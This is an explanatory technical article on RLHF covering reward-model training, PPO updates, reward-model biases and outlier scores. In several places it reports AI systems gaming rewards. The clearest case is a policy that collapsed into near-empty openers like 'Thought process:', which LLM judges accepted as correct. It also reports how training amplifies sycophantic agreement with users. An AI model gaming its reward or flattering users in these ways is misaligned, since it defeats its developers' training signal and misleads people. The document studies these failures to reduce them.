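# Reward-model bias, outlier rewards and unstable policy updates in RLHF

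## How a reward model's score reaches the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mainly for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as tone or helpfulness. Training takes far more judgements than people could supply, so developers collect a limited set and train a second network, the reward model, to imitate them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Researchers call the language model the "policy" because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training shifts the policy's probability towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

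A reward model's score is a proxy reward, which can differ from the response's true quality. The model may consistently score long or flattering answers slightly too high, and it occasionally gives a poor answer a score far above those around it. The policy trains on these scores, so their errors affect its weights. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls. Large errors can also make policy updates erratic. Finding where training could catch such an error requires tracing a score from the human judgements behind it to the change it makes in the policy.

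### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The standard pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model imitates answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers continue training after this step because qualities such as politeness and creativity have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

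One such pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioned that its information was only current to its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it. The annotator may have preferred the answer for its accuracy, length or cautious tone, and the reward model can fit the label with any feature that separates the two texts.

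To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

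A gap of 0 between the scores means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. For a single pair with gap $\Delta$, the pressure to widen the gap is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. This weight is close to 1 where the model ranks the pair firmly the wrong way round (0.95 at a gap of −3) and 0.5 where it scores the two responses alike. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, it vanishes as the model grows confident in the preferred response. At a gap of 5 it is below 0.01. It never turns negative, though. If every label in the data agrees on a pair, nothing in the loss pulls an exaggerated gap back.

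Only differences enter the formula, and this leaves the level of the scores open. Add any constant $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, and it cancels in the subtraction:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Scores of 2 and 1 for two responses to the same prompt fit the preference data as well as scores of 9 and 8, because the difference is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility. A response that scores 9 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, normalised the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's responses.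 This fixes the overall mean and scale but does not remove the offsets between prompts.

By convention, preference datasets usually compare only responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason for this restriction and argues that responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes annotators' labels more reliable. Comparisons across prompts would also help put the reward scores for different prompts on a common scale.

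Reward scores are less reliable on unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues show why with a simplified reward model, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. The loss then depends on the weights only through $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)]$. If the two responses in every training pair match on some feature, the data don't constrain that feature's weight. A policy that later writes text full of that feature will get a score that isn't based on human judgement.

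Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how a cap on response length can make a reward model's scores unpredictable. Developers set the cap to save computing time, but if the policy keeps hitting it, the reward model has to score answers that break off in the middle, unlike the answers it trained on. Lambert recommends scoring only the responses that reach a proper end and penalizing the others.

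### One training step with PPO

The reward model now stays fixed, and reinforcement learning begins. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general, became the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF. It works with four networks at once: the policy $\pi_\theta$, the reward model $r$, a frozen copy of the starting policy called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a critic $V_\phi$. The Greek subscripts stand for the weights that training changes. The aim is a policy with high scores that stays near its starting point:

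$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

A step starts with a prompt $x$. The policy samples a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The reward model scores the finished response, and PPO assigns that score to the last token and zero to every earlier token.

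Next comes the price of drifting. Each token $y_t$ carries its own KL penalty, so that its full reward is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the same construction, a dense penalty on every token and a sparse score at the end. On a single token the penalty can turn into a bonus, when the policy finds the token less likely than the reference model does. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the reason for the term: to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Its strength is easy to overrate. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ for most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward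 models. At 0.05, a token that the policy has made twice as likely as before costs about 0.035. It takes more than 80 such tokens to cancel a score of 3.

The policy now needs to know whether the response did better or worse than expected. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would make later rewards count for less, but Lambert notes that nearly all RLHF work sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the score applies to the response as a whole. The critic estimates the return from the prompt and the tokens written so far as $V_t = V_\phi(x, y_{<t})$. This estimate serves as a baseline, which is subtracted from the return to give the advantage. Since the critic takes the prompt as input, it can learn the arbitrary offset $c(x)$, which then cancels out of the advantage.

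InstructGPT's critic started from the reward model's weights, and many later systems do the same. The critic therefore starts with any errors the reward model has learned.

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts with the surprise at each token, the amount by which the token's reward and the critic's next prediction together differ from its previous prediction:

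$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad V_{T+1} = 0.$$

The advantage of a token is the sum of the surprises from that token onwards, with later ones counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ trades reliance on the critic against variance in the advantage estimate. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's estimate uses only the temporal-difference error at that token, so it varies little between samples but depends heavily on the critic being right. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $G_t - V_t$, the actual return minus the critic's prediction, which relies less on the critic but varies more between samples. According to Lambert, 0.95 is a common default for language models.

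Suppose a four-token response receives a final score of 3, with no KL penalty and $\gamma = 1$. The critic predicted 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at the four tokens.

| Token | Critic's prediction | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.72 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.60 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.10 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

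All four advantages are positive, so the update will make every token of this response more likely, including the second, after which the critic's estimate fell. In a response of realistic length, the surprise at the last token has much less direct effect on the early tokens. If the critic's predictions stay level, that effect shrinks by 5% with each token further back, halving after about 14 tokens. An unexpected final score therefore affects the opening of a long answer mainly through the critic, after later training has taught it to predict such scores from the opening words.

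With the advantages in hand, PPO changes the policy. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy as it was when it wrote the response, and let

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The policy loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

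where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over tokens, the clip function holds the ratio between its two limits, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, the gradient for that token is zero and the push stops. A token with a negative advantage gets the same treatment once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient alive in the opposite case. If a token has a negative advantage and its probability has somehow gone up, the update still pushes it down.

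The clip takes little computation and is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one within a batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to methods that enforce such a limit with more complex mathematics. On the first gradient step the ratio is exactly 1, so the clip is inactive and each token's contribution to the update is proportional to its advantage, even if the score behind it is wrong. The clip acts only on the ratio, so the advantage enters the formula at full size. Some implementations separately rescale the advantages across the batch to mean 0 and variance 1.

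The critic learns from the same batch, by squared error against the returns that actually came in:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) - G_t)^2\big].$$

In the four-token example, every return equals 3, and the last column of the table lists the critic's errors. Under squared error, a prediction that is off by 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as one that is off by 1, and its gradient is ten times as large.

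After one to four gradient steps, the policy generates new responses and the cycle repeats. By then, each score has determined the advantages of its own response and shifted the critic, which supplies the baseline for later responses.

### Noise, bias, spurious reward and outliers

Papers on this subject use several words for a wrong score, sometimes loosely. In principle a score splits into parts,

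$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + b(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

with $q$ the true quality on the scale of the scores, $c$ the harmless offset of the prompt, $b$ the part that comes from features which do not make the response better, and $e$ a remainder that averages to zero over similar responses. Nobody observes these parts separately, which is a large share of the difficulty.

Reward noise is the remainder $e$. For example, a reward model might score two equally good versions of a pancake recipe at 1.1 and 1.5, but such differences cancel over hundreds of recipes. The same text gets the same score each time, so the averaging is over similar responses, not repeated scorings of one response. Much of the noise comes from the annotators. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the gap between the scores, so that someone with a reliability near zero chooses almost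 at random. They also warn that ignoring differences in annotators' values and expertise can bias the reward model. Even in a large dataset, where careless choices average out, a preference shared by most annotators remains.

Reward-model bias is an error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature. For example, a reward model might add 0.3 to any answer formatted in bullet points. This is smaller than the usual gap between a good answer and a mediocre one, so nobody inspecting single scores would notice it. But a larger batch does not reduce the error, and the policy can get the extra reward on every prompt by using bullet points.

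The spurious reward is the amount that such a feature contributes to the score of one response, whereas the bias is a property of the reward model. If an answer about tax deadlines scores 2.1 in bullet points and would score 1.8 as a plain paragraph with the same content, its spurious reward is 0.3.

An outlier reward is defined only by its distance from the other scores. Suppose a reward model scores eight responses to one prompt, giving seven of them between −1 and 2 and the eighth 11. The eighth may be a broken-off answer of the kind Lambert describes, with a meaningless score, or it may deserve its high score. On a hard mathematics problem, perhaps one attempt in eight reaches the solution, and Lambert observes that these rare successes can provide a strong training signal. The score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so any rule that reduces every high score will also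 reduce the deserved ones.

Researchers have proposed four ways to stop a reward model's error from reaching the policy update. Some would repair the reward model so that it doesn't produce the wrong score. Others accept that reward models will err and would bound the score before PPO uses it, which is a form of reward shaping. A third group thinks the critic amplifies the error. They would either stabilise the critic or remove it, as group-based methods do by comparing several responses to the same prompt. A fourth group would keep a critic but design it to predict the deserved part of the return and filter out the rest.

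## Which biases reward models learn, and why some scores are far too high

A reward model learns a bias when a feature that doesn't improve answers appears more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Most of the resulting errors are small and frequent. A few scores are wrong by much more, and explaining them requires looking at how the network converts text into a number.

### How a feature earns reward by association

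Take list formatting. Let $f$ equal 1 if a response contains a list and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the weight of $f$ in the score. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes $w$ upwards with a force of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the two scores. Early in training all gaps are near 0 and every pair counts by half. The force is then half the difference between the share of preferred responses with lists and the share of rejected ones with lists. Any imbalance in the data starts to move the weight, whatever its cause.

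Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

If a reward model could detect only the list, it would minimise its loss on these pairs at $w = \ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. If it could also measure everything else that annotators cared about, the weight would settle at the value of the list itself, which may be zero. Real reward models probably fall in between, because formatting is easy to detect and accuracy is hard. The list then gets some weight for qualities that only accompany it. A confident tone can gain weight in the same way if correct answers tend to be worded confidently. So can particular keywords,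 which policies trained with PPO have sometimes strung together into incoherent text.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that response length correlated with the preference labels in existing datasets. A correlation like this can't show that a reward model is wrong, because longer answers may be more complete and readers may have good reason to like lists.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

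To separate each feature from others that usually accompany it, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as flattery, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of rewriting would affect both sides. For each of the five features, they used 100 questions, collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority verdict. They compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and three general language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

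The team measures skew, which is how often a model favours the version with the added feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice contradicts the human majority on the same pair. The reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, the most striking skew the team reports, but people liked the lists about as much, and the models contradicted the majority on only about 15% of pairs. For length, the skew was only 60.1%, but the models showed substantial miscalibration.

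The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, contradicting the human majority in more than half of the pairs for each. The vague answers made many broad claims, while the specific ones made a few concrete points. Across all features, the models contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The language-model judges favoured the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less for the reward models. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, because a model can choose flattery about as often as people do but on different pairs. A reward model trained on human comparisons may therefore favour flattery less than the AI judges that developers sometimes use in its place.

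The study also traced the errors to the training data. In the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with the human annotators' choices. Jargon is the clearest case of a feature rewarded by association. It correlated with preferred answers in the training data, but its correlation with human preference was lower once the rewriting had isolated it. Fine-tuning on pairs that penalise jargon and vagueness reduces both errors, which is consistent with the errors coming from the data.

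These effect sizes are approximate. With 100 questions per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a difference of a few points between two features means little. All questions were single-turn and in English, and a rewrite by GPT-4o may change more than the feature it targets. The gaps for jargon and vagueness are probably too large for these problems to explain.

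### Near-empty answers that count as correct

A policy that exploits a bias towards lists still has to write answers, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a judge that rewarded responses without them. They were training a policy on reasoning problems, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. It received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO, which became a reward of 1 or 0. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

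The team then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Some of the strings were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every YES was a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

| Judge | False positives, average over ten strings and five test sets | Worst single case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
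|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

VerifyBench, in the last column, is a public test of how well judges grade answers against a reference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded more than 94% of VerifyBench's cases correctly but accepted two thirds of the near-empty strings. An evaluation on ordinary answers would not have revealed this. Claude 4 Sonnet had a low average but accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics questions. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for this kind of grading, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of olympiad-level problems.

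Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts rarely agreed with anyone else's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority over five verdicts cut the 72-billion model's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

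Withholding the question cut the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the problem, finds that the reference answer is right, and outputs YES without checking the response. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't fully explain the errors. Training a judge on truncated answers labelled NO brings the error rate close to zero.

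All of these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A mistaken YES isn't an outlier reward in the usual sense, because it is worth exactly 1 and can't exceed the scale, but the error is as large as the scale allows. If seven real attempts at a hard problem fail and the judge accepts an eighth response that is only a colon, the colon gets the highest score.

### Why a score can be wrong by a wide margin

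A reward model of the standard kind has no fixed scale to limit it. It reads the prompt and response and produces a hidden state $h(x,y)$, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarise the text. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$r(x,y) = W_p^\top h(x,y) = \|W_p\| \cdot \|h(x,y)\| \cdot \cos\psi,$$

where $W_p$ is a list of learned weights, the bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine can't exceed 1, but nothing in the formula holds the product near the usual range of scores. If $\|W_p\| = 1$ and $\cos\psi = 0.05$, a hidden state of norm 40 gives a score of 2, and one of norm 120 gives a score of 6.

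A linear output can turn a small bias into a large error on text unlike the training data. Suppose the hidden state roughly encodes the number of bullet points, and each bullet adds 0.05 to the reward. If answers in the training data have at most eight bullets, the bias adds no more than 0.4 to their scores, but it adds 5 to an answer with a hundred bullets. Annotators never compared such an answer with a better one, so training didn't correct the extrapolation.

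Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar text, as benchmarks confirm, though these benchmarks usually measure how well the models rank responses and not the size of their errors. *reWordBench* (2025) transforms reward models' inputs, for example by paraphrasing, and measures how much their ranking accuracy drops. An added training term reduced the drop in general but not on safety questions, probably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

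The loss adds its own pressure towards wider gaps, which weakens but never reverses. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, worked out which part of the network gives way to it. For one pair, the gradients with respect to the two hidden states are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RM}}}{\partial h(x,y_w)} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,W_p, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{RM}}}{\partial h(x,y_l)} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,W_p.$$

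Since training moves against the gradient, it pushes the preferred response's hidden state along $W_p$ and the rejected one's the opposite way, with equal force. The weights $W_p$ themselves hardly grow. The size of their gradient is

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\cdot\|h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\|.$$

Early in training, the hidden states of the two responses lie close together, which keeps the second factor small. Later, the gap between their rewards is wide and the first factor is small. Developers usually initialise $W_p$ at random with a norm of about 1, and Hong and colleagues found that the norm was still near 1 after training. For the reward gap to widen, the hidden states must therefore move further apart or their difference must align more closely with $W_p$. In two reward models with 3 billion parameters, the mean and variance of the distance between a pair's hidden states both grew throughout training,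 and the tail of very large distances lengthened.

### The spread of hidden-state norms

The team argues from this that excessive spread in the norms $\|h(x,y)\|$ is the main cause of over-optimisation. The idea came from an earlier finding that growing output magnitudes make classifiers overconfident. They use "over-optimisation" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the reward model keeps improving on data like its training set while it stagnates or gets worse on new data. This can happen before any policy trains against it.

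Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It adds to the loss the squared average of all scores in a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training pairs, multiplied by a small weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{RM}} + \lambda \Big(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\Big)^2.$$

The paper presents this as a penalty on outliers and gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient doesn't follow from the formula. Differentiating the squared average gives

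$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BSR}}}{\partial h(x_i,y_{i,j})} = \frac{\bar r}{|\mathcal{B}|}\,W_p,$$

where $\bar r$ is the batch average, so the push is the same for every response. Four scores of 10, −10, 1 and −1 average to zero and incur no penalty at all. Scores of 3, 1, 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 4. The gradient in the paper belongs to a different penalty, on the average of the squared scores. As published, BSR fixes the level that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open and puts no direct pressure on the spread. The reward models with BSR nonetheless had a much narrower spread of norms, and the formula alone does not explain why.

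To test robustness, the team trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from 17 language models. The labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, which served as the "gold" standard of true preference. The four test scenarios combine prompts that the reward model had or hadn't seen with answers from the 17 original models or from four new ones. Performance is measured by accuracy on the in-domain set and by Kendall's τ on the other three. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The scores below are for the reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, and the last column covers four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

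| Scenario | Prompts | Answers from | Plain loss | With BSR | Gain across four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (accuracy) | Seen | Original models | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.000 to 0.005 |
| Prompt-disjoint (τ) | New | Original models | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.001 to 0.023 |
| Response-disjoint (τ) | Seen | New models | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.002 to 0.021 |
| Mutual-disjoint (τ) | New | New models | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.001 to 0.024 |

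BSR came out ahead almost everywhere, and its larger gains were on unfamiliar data, as the hypothesis predicts. But the gains were small compared with the problem. On new prompts, the plain model's τ fell by 0.118 when the answers came from new language models. BSR recovered at most about a fifth of that, which means ranking roughly 1 more pair in 100 correctly.

Three other losses are a better test of the causal claim because they affect the size of the scores in different ways. One pushes preferred scores up and rejected scores down harder than the plain loss does. It did worse than the plain loss in every scenario, as the team had predicted, although they inferred its wider spread of norms and did not report measuring it. A hinge loss removes the pressure to widen the gap between preferred and rejected scores once the gap reaches a set margin. On answers from new models, it slightly helped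 both Llama models and slightly hurt both Qwen models.

The remaining alternative divides each gap by the combined magnitude of the two scores, so that longer hidden states bring no advantage. This should have helped if the spread of norms were the main problem, but it had the worst results of all, with a τ of 0.528 compared with 0.587 for the plain loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and needs only gentle restraint. A simpler possibility is that the division limits the model's confidence too much. The divided gap can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the model can never assign a preference more than about 80% probability, even where the labels are unanimous. If that limit caused the failure, the result is little evidence about norms.

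The experiments give stronger evidence that BSR is a modest improvement than that norm spread is the main cause. A sharper test would penalise the variance of the norms directly and change nothing else. It would also check whether the responses with inflated scores have hidden states with unusually large norms, since the published comparison of norms is only between scenarios.

Results with 8-billion-parameter models were again mixed. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, BSR at its strongest setting raised accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The BSR team gives more weight to the hard pairs because the benchmark's developers found that accuracy on them best predicts how well a policy performs. However, the plain-loss model was a finished one from the Skywork team,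 so other differences in training may account for part of the contrast.

Finally, the team trained policies with RLOO, a group-based method that doesn't use a critic. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, both policies kept raising their proxy reward. The gold score, which stands in for true quality, stagnated in the second half of training for the policy trained with the plain reward model but kept rising for the policy trained with the modified one. This is the most direct evidence that the change to the reward model matters for RLHF, though the gold scores also came from a reward model, the same one that had labelled the training data.

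The 8-billion-parameter reward models were then used to train policies, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After a correction for length, the win rate was 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with BSR. The paper's abstract describes this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a "7% increase", which is the relative change. Answers were 39% shorter with BSR than with the plain reward model. This does not show that BSR removed a length bias, because answers with the plain reward model were already 3% shorter than before RLHF.

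## Why training moves the policy towards wrongly scored responses

A reward model's errors matter only if the policy produces the wrongly scored responses. Before RLHF, the policy may produce them very rarely, but training makes them more frequent. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate the increase.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose the policy could be any distribution over responses. The objective for this prompt is

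$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

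Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

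With the score split as before into quality $q$, prompt offset $c$, bias $b$ and noise $e$, the offset cancels because it multiplies every response by the same amount. The rest becomes a product:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot \exp(q/\beta)\cdot \exp(b/\beta)\cdot \exp(e/\beta).$$

The spurious part of a response's score multiplies its probability by a separate exponential factor, so a point of reward for flattery raises the probability as much as a point for accuracy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify the error when the learned reward differs from true quality.

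### Large rare errors and small common ones

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and all responses to a prompt are equally good. One odd response starts with probability 0.001 and receives a spurious reward bonus of 8. Since $\exp(8)$ is about 2,981, its weight becomes 2.98, compared with 0.999 for all other responses together. Its probability rises to $2.98/3.98$, or about 75%.

Suppose that half of the responses contain a list and that the reward model gives lists a bonus of 1. The weight of responses with lists grows from 0.5 to 1.36 while the weight of the others stays at 0.5, so the share of responses with lists rises from 50% to about 73%.

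The rare response would be much easier to notice than the lists, because it takes over the policy's output and moves the policy 4.6 units of KL divergence from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of surge when their policy collapsed into near-empty openers. The lists move the policy only 0.11 units, and a modest increase in them could pass for a change in style.

Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, which greatly amplifies small biases. At 0.05, the value in most runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a bonus of 0.3 for bullet points multiplies their odds by $\exp(6)$, or about 400. A format that starts in 1% of responses would end up in 80% of them if nothing else in the score offset the bonus.

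Real responses with a feature don't all have the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change for any yes-or-no feature. Let $p$ be the feature's starting probability, $m_1$ the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over starting responses that have it, and $m_0$ the same average over those that don't. The feature's probability then changes by

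$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

The direction in which training moves the policy depends on averages of exponentiated scores, so a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose a user states a false belief and half of the policy's answers agree with it. Every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 99% score 0 and 1% score 6. The average score is 1 for correction and 0.06 for agreement. With a strong KL penalty, $\beta = 5$, training reduces agreement from 50% to about 46%. With $\beta = 1$, it raises agreement to about 65%, because the rare scores of 6 now dominate the exponential average, and a test of the reward model's average scores would miss this effect.

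A confident starting policy effectively eliminates amplification only when scores are moderate. Shapira and colleagues note that the factor $p(1-p)$ nearly vanishes for such a policy, and conclude that this effectively eliminates amplification in general. But in the odd-response example, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, and the response's probability still rises by 75 percentage points.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The team then used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured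 it and fell on the others. Because the same reward model measured the preference and selected the responses, this result mostly confirms the mathematics. The 30–40% figure is more informative, but the model that wrote the answers was instructed to agree or correct, and its answers without those instructions might score differently.

### Whether the policy ever finds the response

The formula for $\pi^*$ covers every possible response, but PPO learns only from those that the policy samples. If a type of response has probability 0.001, a batch of 512 contains at least one with probability

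$$1 - 0.999^{512} \approx 0.40.$$

After ten batches, the chance of having sampled a wrongly scored response is above 99%. If the probability of such a response is one in a million, it appears only about once in 2,000 batches of 512, and a training run may end before the policy samples one. The optimum can therefore be a poor predictor of how training affects very rare errors, however high their scores.

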